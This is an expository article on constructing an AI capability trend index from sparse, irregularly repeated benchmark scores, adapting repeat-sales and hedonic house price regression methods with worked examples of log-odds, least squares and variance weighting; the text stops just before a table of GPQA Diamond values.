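# Building a capability trend index from irregularly repeated benchmark measurements of AI systems

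## Why benchmark records of AI progress are sparse and uneven

A capability trend index is a series of numbers that summarises how capable AI systems were at successive dates. It is built from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. A model is a particular trained AI system with a name and a release date, such as GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on a benchmark is usually the share of tasks it gets right.

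Building an index takes more than compiling scores, because not every model has been tested on every benchmark and some benchmarks have not stayed hard enough to separate the models.

### Saturation

Each benchmark is useful only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. A benchmark is saturated when scores bunch near the maximum, as they would for two strong recent models on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning.

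Scores on a new benchmark can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every frontier system it tested scored below 1%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, and had a near-perfect score with a custom adapter (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, said that the capabilities METR tracks "are getting harder to measure".

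The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends a good deal on the definition of saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then compute a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. They class values of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, and 29 of 60 benchmarks reached that level.

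They also shrink each test's size to its square root before computing the noise, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate, and this choice matters. Take a 400-question test with a top score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%. With the shrunken size of 20 the formula gives 0.93, "very high" saturation. With all 400 questions it gives 0.24, "low". (Their own sensitivity check has the same flavour: the ordering of the benchmarks barely moves, but only 18% of them stay in the same class.)

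Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses a stricter rule and finds far less saturation. Zhu counts a benchmark as saturated once half of the strongest tenth of models score within five points of the maximum, and only three of 64 benchmarks qualify. One of them, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, was published in December 2024 and saturated in 2026.

### A table that is mostly holes

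The record can be laid out as a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Zhu had 782 models, 64 benchmarks and 4,605 scores, but some of those scores fall in the same cell, so 3,796 cells are filled. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) covers more benchmarks but fills no larger share of its table.

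| Dataset | Models | Benchmarks | Cells | Cells with a score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | 6,802 | 1,324 | 19.5% |
| Zhu | 782 | 64 | 50,048 | 3,796 | 7.6% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, raw | 188 | 316 | 59,408 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, filtered | 84 | 133 | 11,172 | 2,604 | 23.3% |

Two of the tables are fuller because their makers left out models or benchmarks with few scores. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight.

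Comparing two models directly requires scores for both on the same benchmark, so a table that is only 7.6% full allows fewer comparisons than that share suggests. If Zhu's scores were spread at random across the table, two randomly chosen models would have about 0.37 benchmarks in common on average (64 × 0.076²), and most pairs would share none. Real scores cluster, with popular models tested on popular benchmarks, so well-known models share many benchmarks and obscure ones share hardly any.

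Some results are missing because tests are expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs of roughly $17,000 to $50,000 for a single run of one model at one setting. Other results are missing out of habit. Leaderboards rarely run every model on every benchmark, as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes, and developers report new models on different suites from those they used for older ones. There can also be gaps within a benchmark that has many scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes sparse data, where few models have any result on a task, from unpaired data, where two models both have results but answered largely different questions.

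The available scores vary in quality. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, produced 23% of Zhu's scores itself. Independent leaderboards produced 34%, the models' own developers produced 26%, and the rest have no attribution. Developers testing their own models produced 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that Zhu uses to link older models to newer ones, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

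Scores also depend on the test setup. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the variation between identical runs at one to three points, and the variation between harnesses (the software that feeds tasks to the model and collects its answers) at more than five. The difference between harnesses can be much larger. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

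Capability estimates are less precise for older models. The typical standard error for models released in 2024 is about twice that for models released in 2026, mainly because people run the latest models on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected the newest models to have the least precise estimates, since they score near the top on so many tests.

### Three dates, and two kinds of repetition

Every score involves three dates, which are when the model came out, when someone tested it, and when the benchmark came out. These can fall in almost any order. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, came out in January 2025, but of the 161 models in Zhu's data with both a WeirdML score and a release date, 25 came out earlier and were tested retroactively.

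For a trend in capability, the date that belongs on the horizontal axis is the model's release. A model from 2023 that someone tests in 2026 is evidence about 2023, and plotting it at the test date would make progress look as if it had gone into reverse. The other two dates are still worth keeping. The test date fixes which harness and which version of the questions applied. The publication date matters because a model that came out before a benchmark could hardly have met its questions in training, whereas a later model might have. (Even these dates are less solid than one would like: Ho and colleagues date FrontierMath to February 2025 and Zhu dates it to November 2024.)

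Testers repeat benchmarks in two ways. They may give one benchmark to successive models, which produces a repeat pair, meaning two scores on the same benchmark at two dates. The difference between the scores is evidence about progress between the two releases. They may also give the same benchmark again to one deployed model. Progress should then be zero, so any difference comes from chance, the test setup, or a change the provider made to the service without changing the model's name.

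In Zhu's table, 357 cells hold more than one published score, with an average of a little over three per cell. These scores help in judging how much results vary, but they are not clean retests, because they may come from different people or different setups. An analyst should not count a retest with a better harness as new progress.

### Why averaging the available scores fails

Averaging whatever scores each model has can mislead, as in this invented example with three models and two benchmarks. The hard test did not exist when the first two models came out, and nobody ever ran it on them, so the figures in brackets show what they would have scored.

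| Model | Released | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores | Average if every cell had a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 80% | (7%) | 80% | 43.5% |
| B | July 2025 | 90% | (14%) | 90% | 52% |
| C | January 2026 | 95% | 26% | 60.5% | 60.5% |

The average of the available scores rises by ten points and then falls by almost thirty, even though C beats B on the only test both took. The drop comes entirely from the addition of the hard test. A single model's average can fall for the same reason. If someone now runs the hard test on B, its average drops from 90% to 52%.

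A model's average score can also overstate its ability if the developer reports only the tests on which it did well. Grading each model against the others on the same benchmark does not help much, because the hard tests are mostly run on strong, recent models. A respectable result on a hard test then looks mediocre, and an old model can look strong on an old test because it is compared with weak models.

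The last column shows that the average rises steadily when every cell is filled, so averaging itself does not cause the problem. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, describes an index that is a weighted average of nine tests. This works for comparing models that have all taken the same nine tests, but the problem returns whenever the list of tests changes.

### Log-odds, and why changes are easier to read than levels

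Percentage points are an awkward unit for progress. Going from 50% to 60% and going from 89% to 99% are both gains of ten points, but the first cuts the errors by a fifth and the second cuts them from eleven in a hundred to one. The usual remedy is to convert a score p, written as a number between 0 and 1, into log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising a score from 50% to 60% increases its log-odds from 0 to 0.41. Raising it from 89% to 99% increases its log-odds from 2.09 to 4.60, a gain of 2.50, or about six times as much. The log-odds scale is symmetric, so a rise from 1% to 11% is also a gain of 2.50.

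In the invented table, moving from B to C is worth five points on the easy test and twelve on the hard one, which looks like a disagreement. In log-odds the two gains are 0.75 and 0.77. (The numbers were chosen to come out that way. Real benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with capability, which is one reason for estimating capability and difficulty together, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index.)

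Converting scores to log-odds magnifies small differences near 0% and 100%. On a 200-question test, one extra correct answer can move a model from 99% to 99.5%, which adds 0.70 in log-odds, more than the whole step from 50% to 60%. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI and Zhu both move them inward by 0.001 before fitting. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model with no knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, so scores need rescaling before conversion.

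The data do not show that log-odds is the only right scale, either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried seven ways of transforming scores when predicting missing cells. Log-odds gave a typical error of 4.6 points, and two of the alternatives did practically as well. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* used a different prediction method and found no improvement from log-odds on the measures where it tested the scale. The better argument for log-odds is its effect on differences between scores.

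Suppose, as a first approximation, that the log-odds of a score equal the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Then a single score cannot separate the two. A result of 60% might come from a strong model on a hard test or from a weak model on an easy one. Subtract two scores on the same benchmark, however, and the difficulty drops out:

(capability of C − difficulty) − (capability of B − difficulty) = capability of C − capability of B

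Comparing models on the same test doesn't require knowing how hard the test was. The finished index is also a relative measure. Epoch AI says the absolute values of its own index are meaningless by themselves, but comparisons between models are meaningful.

The cancellation works only for factors that stayed the same. Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with no change to the model. The two results are 3.7 apart in log-odds, five times the invented gain from B to C.

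### What an index has to do

The first requirement is to measure change by comparing scores within a single benchmark, using the same questions and as nearly as possible the same setup. The index has to link these comparisons across benchmarks without ever comparing a score on an easy test directly with a score on a hard one.

A capability index also has to weight each comparison by its reliability. Artificial Analysis uses one test with 40 problems and another with 3,000 questions. For a model that gets half of them right in a single pass, the standard error is about eight percentage points on the first and under one point on the second, so an index that counted both equally would lose most of the larger test's precision. Scores near 0% or 100% also deserve little weight, because models with a wide range of capabilities could all get them. Epoch AI's index includes only models with at least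 four scores between 10% and 90%.

Finally, an index has to report its uncertainty, both for each model and for the trend. Akhtar and colleagues ask leaderboards to publish confidence intervals and not to treat gains within the noise as progress. With so many gaps in the table, a single margin of error for all models would be badly wrong. Across Zhu's 782 models, the standard error of estimated capability ranges from 0.033 to 3.337, a hundredfold difference.

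## Building an index from repeat measurements of the same benchmark

Statisticians who measure house prices met the same problem decades earlier. Few houses sell in any quarter, and most of those did not sell in the quarter before. If an unusual number of expensive houses sell, the median price rises even if no house has gained value, as Case and Shiller (1987) explain in *Prices of Single Family Homes Since 1970*. In 1963, the economists Bailey, Muth and Nourse proposed using only houses that have sold at least twice and building the index from each house's change in price. Several of the main American house price indices derive from this method, known as repeat-sales regression, and Statistics Canada's *Methodology of the Residential Property Price Index (RPPI)* (2019) describes a version for resale homes in six cities.

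### The regression for houses

The method starts from the assumption that the log of a house's price is a sum of three parts:

ln(price of house i in period t) = δₜ + γᵢ + noise

Here δₜ is the general price level in period t, and γᵢ covers everything lasting about the house, such as its size and its street. For a house that sold first in period f and again in period s, subtracting one log price from the other gives

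ln(second price) − ln(first price) = δₛ − δ_f + noise

The house's own term γᵢ cancels, so estimating the index doesn't require data on the house's size or location. A benchmark's difficulty cancels in the same way.

Bailey, Muth and Nourse used least squares to find the values of δ that best fit all the pairs. Their regression has one row for each pair of sales and one column for each period except period 0, the base period, where the log index is defined as zero. A row has −1 in the column for the period of the first sale, +1 in the column for the period of the second, and 0 everywhere else. There is no intercept, because a house that sells twice in the same period should show no change. The fitted coefficients are the log index, and exponentiating them gives the price index.

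If the noise in different pairs is uncorrelated and equally large, no other linear unbiased estimate is more precise. (Case and Shiller dispute the "equally large" part, and give less weight to pairs with a long gap between sales.)

### Treating a benchmark as a house

The method carries over to AI with a change of labels.

| Housing | AI |
|---|---|
| A house | A benchmark |
| A sale | The best score at a date |
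| Change in log price | Change in log-odds |
| General price level | Frontier capability |
| A renovation between two sales | A new harness, or revised questions |

Nobody appears to have published a repeat-sales index of AI capability as of December 2026. The version described here is adapted from the housing method and has no track record on AI data. In the closest published work, Ho and colleagues estimate capability and difficulty jointly, and Zhu indexes the prices of AI services.

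Taking the best score as the "sale" is natural for an index of the frontier, but it has some awkward consequences. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the same quantity, the running maximum over all models, to trace growth on five benchmarks.

The two scores in a pair may come from rival companies' models with different strengths. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' framework predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An index of best scores therefore describes the best available result on each test, and there may be no single model that achieves all of those results.

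Luck can also raise the index. The highest score among five equally able models will on average lie 1.16 standard errors above their true level, and the highest among twenty will lie 1.87 above. So the index can rise just because people tested more models.

A running maximum has a value at every date, whether or not anyone ran the test. If new models were tested and none beat the record, the change is zero. If no new model was tested, there is no repeat measurement, and carrying the old record forward would add a false zero to the regression.

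### A worked example

In an example with three benchmarks and three periods, benchmark A has scores in periods 0 and 1, B in periods 1 and 2, and C in periods 0 and 2.

| Benchmark | First score | Second score | Change in log-odds | Column for period 1 | Column for period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% (period 0) | 60% (period 1) | 1.2528 | +1 | 0 |
| B | 50% (period 1) | 85% (period 2) | 1.7346 | −1 | +1 |
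| C | 10% (period 0) | 80% (period 2) | 3.5835 | 0 | +1 |

Write I₁ and I₂ for the index in periods 1 and 2. Least squares picks the values that minimise

(I₁ − 1.2528)² + (I₂ − I₁ − 1.7346)² + (I₂ − 3.5835)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to I₁ and I₂ to zero gives two equations:

2I₁ − I₂ = 1.2528 − 1.7346 = −0.4818

2I₂ − I₁ = 1.7346 + 3.5835 = 5.3181

The solution is I₁ = 1.45 and I₂ = 3.38, with I₀ = 0. Relative to period 0, the frontier's odds of success on a task rose about 4.3-fold by period 1 and about 30-fold by period 2. A benchmark with a best score of 50% in period 0 should therefore have a best score of roughly 81% in period 1 and 97% in period 2.

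Without C, the index would just chain A and B together and run 0, 1.25, 2.99. C has no score in period 1, and yet including it moves the estimate for period 1. This is because C covers both periods and B covers the second, so the difference between them is an indirect measurement of the first: 3.584 − 1.735 = 1.849. That figure contains the noise of two pairs, so it gets half the weight of A's direct measurement:

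I₁ = (2 × 1.253 + 1.849) / 3 = 1.45

The estimate for the second period is calculated the same way. B gives a direct estimate of 1.735, C minus A gives an indirect estimate of 2.331, and their weighted average is 1.93. If all three pairs are equally noisy, including C cuts the variance of each one-period estimate by a third.

C rose by 0.60 more than A and B together. Least squares spreads that disagreement evenly, putting each one-period step 0.20 above the directly measured change and the two-period total 0.20 below C's. Since all three misfits are the same size, they don't show which benchmark is out of line. A real index would need many more pairs to identify an odd benchmark.

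Any pair of scores that starts in an earlier period can change index values that have already been published. At the end of period 1, an analyst would have published 1.25 for that period, and would have had to revise it to 1.45 once the scores from period 2 came in. Epoch AI fits its index jointly across all its data, so its past values can change as well.

### When a benchmark has more than two scores

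Another method is to regress the log-odds themselves, rather than their differences, on one effect for each benchmark and one for each period. When every benchmark has exactly two scores, this gives the same index as differencing, as *House Price Indexes* (de Haan and van de Laar, 2021) shows for houses.

Subtracting any candidate index from a benchmark's two scores leaves two values, and the best-fitting benchmark effect is their average. The two residuals are therefore equal and opposite, each half the size of the gap between the benchmark's observed change and the change in the index. Their squares add up to half the square of that gap. Summed over all benchmarks, the squared residuals are exactly half of what the repeat-sales regression minimises, so the same index minimises both.

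Benchmark C can serve as a check. Its log-odds are −2.197 in period 0 and 1.386 in period 2. Subtracting the index leaves −2.197 and −1.999, which average −2.098, so the residuals are −0.099 and 0.099. Each is half the size of C's misfit of 0.199 in the first regression.

In this version, a benchmark with only one score has no influence on the index, because the benchmark's own effect fits that score perfectly whatever value the index takes.

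With three or more scores, the two methods differ. Suppose a benchmark has scores in periods 0, 1 and 2, and the score in period 1 is too high by chance. The first change is then too large and the second too small by the same amount. If the errors in the scores are independent and have equal variance, the errors in consecutive changes have a correlation of −1/2. The standard repeat-sales regression treats these errors as uncorrelated, as if the two changes came from different houses.

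Suppose the changes listed under A and B had come from a single benchmark with scores at all three dates. The error in the middle score would cancel over the full span, so this benchmark's total change of 2.99 would be as reliable as C's 3.58. The model with benchmark and period effects weights the two totals equally and gives an index of 0, 1.40, 3.29. The pair regression still gives 0, 1.45, 3.38, because it treats this benchmark's total as twice as noisy as C's.

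This hardly matters for houses. De Haan and van de Laar found almost no difference between the two indices, even in the small Dutch city of Assen. But most houses seldom sell. In *An Autoregressive Approach to House Price Modeling*, Nagaraja, Brown and Zhao (2011) counted about 164,000 Chicago houses that sold more than once between 1985 and 2004, and only a fifth of them sold more than twice. Benchmarks can have longer histories. The dataset in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) contains 1,552 new records on 435 benchmarks, with up to 14 successive best results on a single benchmark.

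The version with benchmark and period effects is usually the safer choice for AI data if the errors are mostly independent test noise. If a benchmark's deviations from the common trend instead build up over time, like a random walk, consecutive changes do not share an error and the pair regression is better.

### Periods that no chain of pairs connects

Suppose now that the only data are benchmark A, covering periods 0 and 1, and a newer benchmark D, which went from 20% in period 2 to 45% in period 3. D's change in log-odds is 1.19. The index is then

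0, 1.25, x, x + 1.19

where x can be any number. Progress between periods 1 and 2 might have been enormous or nil, and the fit would be perfect either way. Some software will drop a column at this point and print a full set of coefficients anyway. The result looks like an index, but the gap in the middle is arbitrary.

Each period can be drawn as a dot and each repeat pair as a line joining two dots. Two periods are comparable only if a path of lines connects them. The path can be indirect, like the one through B and C. If the dots fall into separate groups, the data determine the index within each group but not how far apart the groups are on the index.

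Ho and colleagues face the same ambiguity in their joint model. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so they fix the constant by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero. This is enough only if the data form one connected group. Two separate groups have two free constants, and fixing one benchmark's difficulty settles only one of them.

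A tester can fill in a missing past score by running a new benchmark on an old model, as long as the model is still available. A house price index can't be filled in this way, because nobody can add a sale to a past year. Suppose a tester runs D on the best model from period 1, and the model scores 12%. D's log-odds then rose by 0.61 between periods 1 and 2, and the index becomes 0, 1.25, 1.86, 3.04.

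The link now depends entirely on that single result, though. Had the old model scored 8% instead of 12%, every index value from period 2 onwards would be 0.45 higher. An index can be connected and still depend on one result at some dates, so it makes sense to count how many independent pairs cross each date.

Shorter periods show more detail but leave fewer pairs of measurements to connect each period to the others. Nagaraja and colleagues grouped nearly twenty years of house sales into quarters to have enough in each quarter, even though they had hundreds of thousands of sales in the larger cities.

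Averaging the changes for each pair of dates, then fitting the index to those averages with equal weights, is also risky when the data are sparse. A pair of dates linked by one benchmark then counts as much as a pair linked by twenty. De Haan and van de Laar tested the equivalent method on house prices, and in Assen it produced a far more volatile index than the repeat-sales method. Weighting each average by the number of measurement pairs behind it gives the ordinary repeat-sales result.

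### Does the benchmark stay the same?

The house must be the same at both sales. Case and Shiller had good records of each property and dropped pairs of sales where the number of rooms had changed, someone had modernised the kitchen or a bathroom, or the property's condition had changed by two grades. This left 39,210 usable pairs from 952,606 sales.

The same screening makes sense for benchmarks. An analyst would drop a pair of scores if the second came from a different harness, a revised question set or a setup that newly allowed tools. Alternatively, the analyst could treat the revised benchmark as a new one.

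Ageing is harder to deal with, because no record shows when it happened. Houses wear out, which pulls a repeat-sales index below the price trend for a house of constant age. Ageing may push a benchmark index the other way, because questions leak into training data and scores rise without any gain in ability. Suppose leakage adds 0.1 to every benchmark's log-odds in every period. Each one-period pair gains 0.1 and each two-period pair gains 0.2, so the index rises by an extra 0.1 per period and the residuals do not change. No check of how well the regression fits could detect this. Separating leakage from real gains in ability would take outside evidence, such as fresh questions of known difficulty.

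### Lost data and unusual survivors

The most common complaint about the repeat-sales method is that it discards data. Nagaraja, Brown and Wachter's *Repeat Sales House Price Index Methodology* found that houses that sold only once made up between 33% and 64% of all sales in 20 American metropolitan areas. De Haan and van de Laar lost 40% of 4.9 million Dutch sales, partly to data cleaning and partly because some houses sold only once.

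Popular AI benchmarks rarely have just one score, so discarding those that do loses less data. Keeping only the best score at each date loses more. The data of Ho and colleagues contain about 35 scores per benchmark, most of them from models that never held a record. These scores don't measure the frontier directly, but a joint model can use them to help estimate how hard each benchmark is. A regression on best scores discards them.

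The more serious worry is that the benchmarks with repeat scores are unusual. In housing, the 2011 paper by Nagaraja and colleagues cites studies from Sweden and California in which houses that sold repeatedly were older, smaller and more modest than other houses. De Haan and van de Laar found that the houses sold most often gained value somewhat faster in upswings. An index built from a short stretch of data contains mostly such houses. In Amsterdam, the index built by chaining short windows rose faster than the one that used all 26 years at once.

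Lists of AI records could easily produce the same bias. A benchmark appears on such a list a second time only when somebody beats the old record, so a benchmark whose first record still stands contributes no pair. If the log-odds on three benchmarks truly changed by 1.0, 0.2 and 0 over a period, the average change would be 0.4, but a list of records would include only the first two and give 0.6. Later revisions would lower the index as the slow benchmarks got their second records.

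*Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* kept only benchmarks with eight or more records. This is reasonable for its purpose of studying how records improve, but in an index it would favour benchmarks whose records were broken most often. Correcting this bias means also including attempts that failed to beat the record, which requires a source that publishes every result.

### Unequal responses to the same progress

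The regression also assumes that a given amount of progress moves every benchmark's log-odds by the same amount, apart from noise. The equivalent assumption for house prices, that they rise at the same rate everywhere, does not quite hold. After mid-2013, prices rose faster in the west of the Netherlands than elsewhere, and a national index averages the regional rates.

The problem is worse for benchmarks because the mix changes so quickly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes a "moving battery", in which tests become uninformative as they saturate and others replace them. Suppose capability grows by one unit in each of two periods, and only one benchmark is available in each. Scores rise by 2 log-odds per unit of capability on the first benchmark and by 0.5 on the second. The index then rises by 2 in the first period and 0.5 in the second, so an observer would report a sharp slowdown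 even though capability grew at the same rate in both.

Using several overlapping benchmarks reduces the distortion, but it doesn't average out if newer tests are systematically steeper or shallower than older ones. It could also be present in the three-benchmark example, where C may have risen faster than A and B because of noise or because it is a steeper test. The main reason to move to a joint model is to estimate a slope for each benchmark.

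### Using the single measurements after all

The oldest rival to repeat sales is hedonic regression, which predicts a price from the characteristics of the house. The usual form is

ln(price) = constant + period effect + β₁ × (floor area) + β₂ × (bedrooms) + … + noise

and the period effects are the index. Every sale counts, including the single ones. In exchange, the analyst has to know what makes a house valuable and have data on it, and anything missing from the list can end up in the period effects.

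When a builder replaces one house design with another, Statistics Canada uses a hedonic regression to estimate what the new design would have cost in the previous period, so the new design can enter the index immediately.

A hedonic capability index would replace each benchmark's own effect with measurable features, such as its subject, its answer format and the time its tasks take a human expert. A new benchmark with only one score could then contribute immediately. But these features would have to predict difficulty well, and a benchmark's difficulty often surprises even the people who built it. An index built from pairs of repeat measurements on the same benchmark doesn't need to predict difficulty.

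Existing AI work controls for characteristics of the models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) takes scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and splits their growth into contributions from the models' scale, the company that made them and progress shared by all companies. The shared part comes from period effects, as in a hedonic price index, but it measures progress at a given scale. The gains from building bigger models are counted separately, so the period effects alone would understate how far the frontier had moved.

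Zhu's price index shows how much the choice between matching and hedonic adjustment can matter. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched index, which follows each AI model's own price, fell by 0.07 a year in logs, and the hedonic index, which adjusts for capability, fell by 0.51 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). They differed because existing models barely changed in price, while new ones offered more capability for similar money. In the three months with the largest movements, continuing listings shifted the log index by at most 0.002.

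Zhu's matched index misses most of the progress because it follows models, and a new model has no earlier price to compare with. A repeat-sales index of capability need not have this problem because it follows benchmarks, and a new model provides the next score on a test that already has a history. It would still miss progress visible only on new benchmarks, until those benchmarks have scores at a second date.

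Nagaraja and colleagues proposed a compromise in their 2011 paper that needs only prices, dates and addresses. It treats all the sales of one house as a short time series. A house's first log price is the sum of an overall mean, a period effect, an effect for its postal area and a deviation u. At later sales the deviation follows

u(now) = φ^gap × u(previous sale) + noise

where φ lies between −1 and 1 (in practice it is positive for houses) and the gap is the number of periods between the two sales. A house that was expensive for its area at the last sale will probably still be expensive, but less surely as time passes. A single sale has no earlier price to lean on, so it counts for less.

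If φ were 0.95 per quarter, the noise variance of a resale after one year would be about a third of a single sale's. After five years it would be 87%, and the earlier price would hardly help.

There is no true house price index to check these methods against, so Nagaraja, Brown and Wachter compared five of them by how well they predicted sales left out of the fitting. The autoregressive index did best overall. The same test would suit a capability index, with each method fitted to some of the benchmark scores and judged by how well it predicts the rest.

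The autoregressive method could still bias the index if applied to benchmarks unchanged. It gets information from a single sale by assuming that the house is fairly typical for its area. New benchmarks are not typical, because their makers design them to be harder than the old ones, and Ho and colleagues find that estimated difficulty has risen over time. The method would treat a lone score of 5% on a new test as evidence of a weak frontier and lower the index, much as the hard test lowered the simple average. Adding a term for the benchmark's publication date would remove part of this bias, but the index would then depend on how well that term captured the rise in difficulty.

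## Weighting each pair by its time gap and its test noise

The unweighted regression gives every repeat pair the same influence on the index. Two scores three months apart on a 3,000-question test count as much as two scores three years apart on a 40-question test. For house prices, Case and Shiller gave less weight to pairs of sales that were far apart in time. A benchmark index can also give less weight to pairs with noisier scores, because the noise in a score depends partly on the number of questions, which is usually public.

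### Why a long gap makes a pair less reliable

Individual houses drift away from the market. Some owners keep up their houses better than others, and neighbourhoods improve or decline. Case and Shiller therefore wrote the log price of house i at time t as

ln(price) = Cₜ + Hᵢₜ + Nᵢₜ

Cₜ is the city's price level, which the index should measure. Hᵢₜ is a random walk that moves by an independent random step each quarter, so the house keeps any deviation it has built up. Nᵢₜ is noise from the sale itself, such as a hurried buyer paying too much, and does not affect the next sale.

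For a house that sells in period f and again in period s, the change in log price is

(Cₛ − C_f) + (Hₛ − H_f) + (Nₛ − N_f)

Everything after the first bracket is error. The random walk took s − f independent steps between the sales, each with variance σ_h², so it contributes the gap times σ_h². The two sales each contribute their own noise variance, σ_N². Since all these errors are independent, their variances add:

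variance of a pair's error = 2σ_N² + gap × σ_h²

Even a house that sells twice in quick succession has the first part. Every further quarter adds another σ_h².

### Three regressions

Nobody knows the two variances in advance, so Case and Shiller estimated them from the data in three stages.

1. Run the unweighted regression and keep each pair's residual, the part of its price change that the index doesn't explain.
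2. Regress the squared residuals on the gap. A squared residual is a crude estimate of that pair's error variance, so the constant estimates 2σ_N² and the slope estimates σ_h².
3. Divide each pair's row of data by the square root of its fitted variance, and run the first regression again.

Nagaraja, Brown and Wachter (2010), in *House Price Index Methodology*, object to the last stage. They say that it weights pairs by the reciprocal of the standard deviation, when the most precise estimate needs the reciprocal of the variance. The objection doesn't apply to the procedure as Case and Shiller describe it. Least squares works with squared residuals, so dividing a row by the standard deviation divides its squared residual by the variance. (It would apply to someone who typed the reciprocal of the standard deviation into the "weights" option of a statistics program, which is an easy mistake to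 make.)

The table shows the second-stage estimates from the pairs left after Case and Shiller's screening. These pairs come from four metropolitan areas between 1970 and 1986. The last two columns are calculated from the constant and the slope.

| City | Clean pairs | Constant (2σ_N²) | Slope per quarter (σ_h²) | Noise in one sale | Gap at which drift equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8,945 | 0.0098 | 0.00076 | 7.0% | 12.9 quarters |
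| Chicago | 15,530 | 0.0092 | 0.00101 | 6.8% | 9.1 quarters |
| Dallas | 6,669 | 0.0088 | 0.00130 | 6.6% | 6.8 quarters |
| San Francisco | 8,066 | 0.0058 | 0.00138 | 5.4% | 4.2 quarters |

(Case and Shiller print 6.33% for the noise in Dallas, probably a slip, since their own constant gives 6.63%.)

All four slopes are positive and statistically significant at the 1% level. In Atlanta, a pair of sales 50 quarters apart has a fitted variance of 0.048, compared with 0.011 for a pair one quarter apart, so it gets less than 25% of the weight of the closer pair.

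### How much weighting changes a house price index

The weights made little difference in Atlanta and Chicago, where quarterly changes in the weighted and unweighted indices had correlations of 0.984 and 0.975. The correlations were lower in Dallas (0.858) and San Francisco (0.872), where drift exceeds noise after a shorter time gap. For changes over a full year, the correlations were at least 0.969 in every city.

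So weighting mostly affects short-run movements, which a repeat-sales index also measures worst. In Case and Shiller's four cities, the standard deviation of quarterly changes was only 1.35 to 1.64 times their average standard error, compared with 2.7 to 4.0 times for annual changes.

When Nagaraja and colleagues compared indices by how well they predicted held-out sales, Case and Shiller's weighting made the predictions worse in 15 of 20 cities, though never by more than 0.4%. The test isn't very sensitive, because most of the error in predicting the price of one house is specific to that house, and a better index can't reduce it.

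Today's Case-Shiller index reduces the weight of pairs with long gaps less than Case and Shiller's 1987 estimates would. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Home Price Indices Methodology*, a pair of sales ten years apart in a large metropolitan area gets 20% to 45% less weight than a pair six months apart. The 1987 estimates for Atlanta imply 72% less weight.

*Alternative Methods of Increasing the Precision of Weighted Repeat Sales House Prices* (Dreiman and Pennington-Cross, 2004) reports a larger effect. It allowed houses that had risen faster than the index to have a different error variance from houses that had risen more slowly. The index fell in all ten states studied, with average revisions ranging from 0.5% to 5.5%. At least part of that fall looks like a product of the method. The fast risers usually had the larger variance, so they got less weight, which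 lowers the average whatever the market did. A pair's weight should depend on things like its time gap and the size of the test, not on the change it measured.

### Drift in benchmarks

The same model works for benchmarks with log-odds in place of log prices:

log-odds(best score on benchmark b at time t) = Cₜ − D_b + H_bt + N_bt

Cₜ is now frontier capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, which cancels within a pair. H_bt is benchmark-specific drift, the movement of one benchmark's scores away from the common trend.

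Much of this drift probably comes from developers working on particular skills. Ho and colleagues read the residuals of their joint model as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for multimodal tasks, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse. If a developer adds a great many programming problems to its training data, scores on coding benchmarks get ahead of the trend. They will mostly stay ahead, because later models tend to keep what worked, and the next push in some direction adds to whatever deviation is already there. A random walk is a reasonable first description of that process. (Questions that leak into training data can also push one benchmark off the trend.)

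### Noise in a single score

N_bt includes sampling noise, which arises because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the variance of p is p(1 − p)/n. Near p, a small change in the score moves the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives

variance of a log-odds score ≈ 1 / (n × p × (1 − p))

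GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, for which the formula gives these values.

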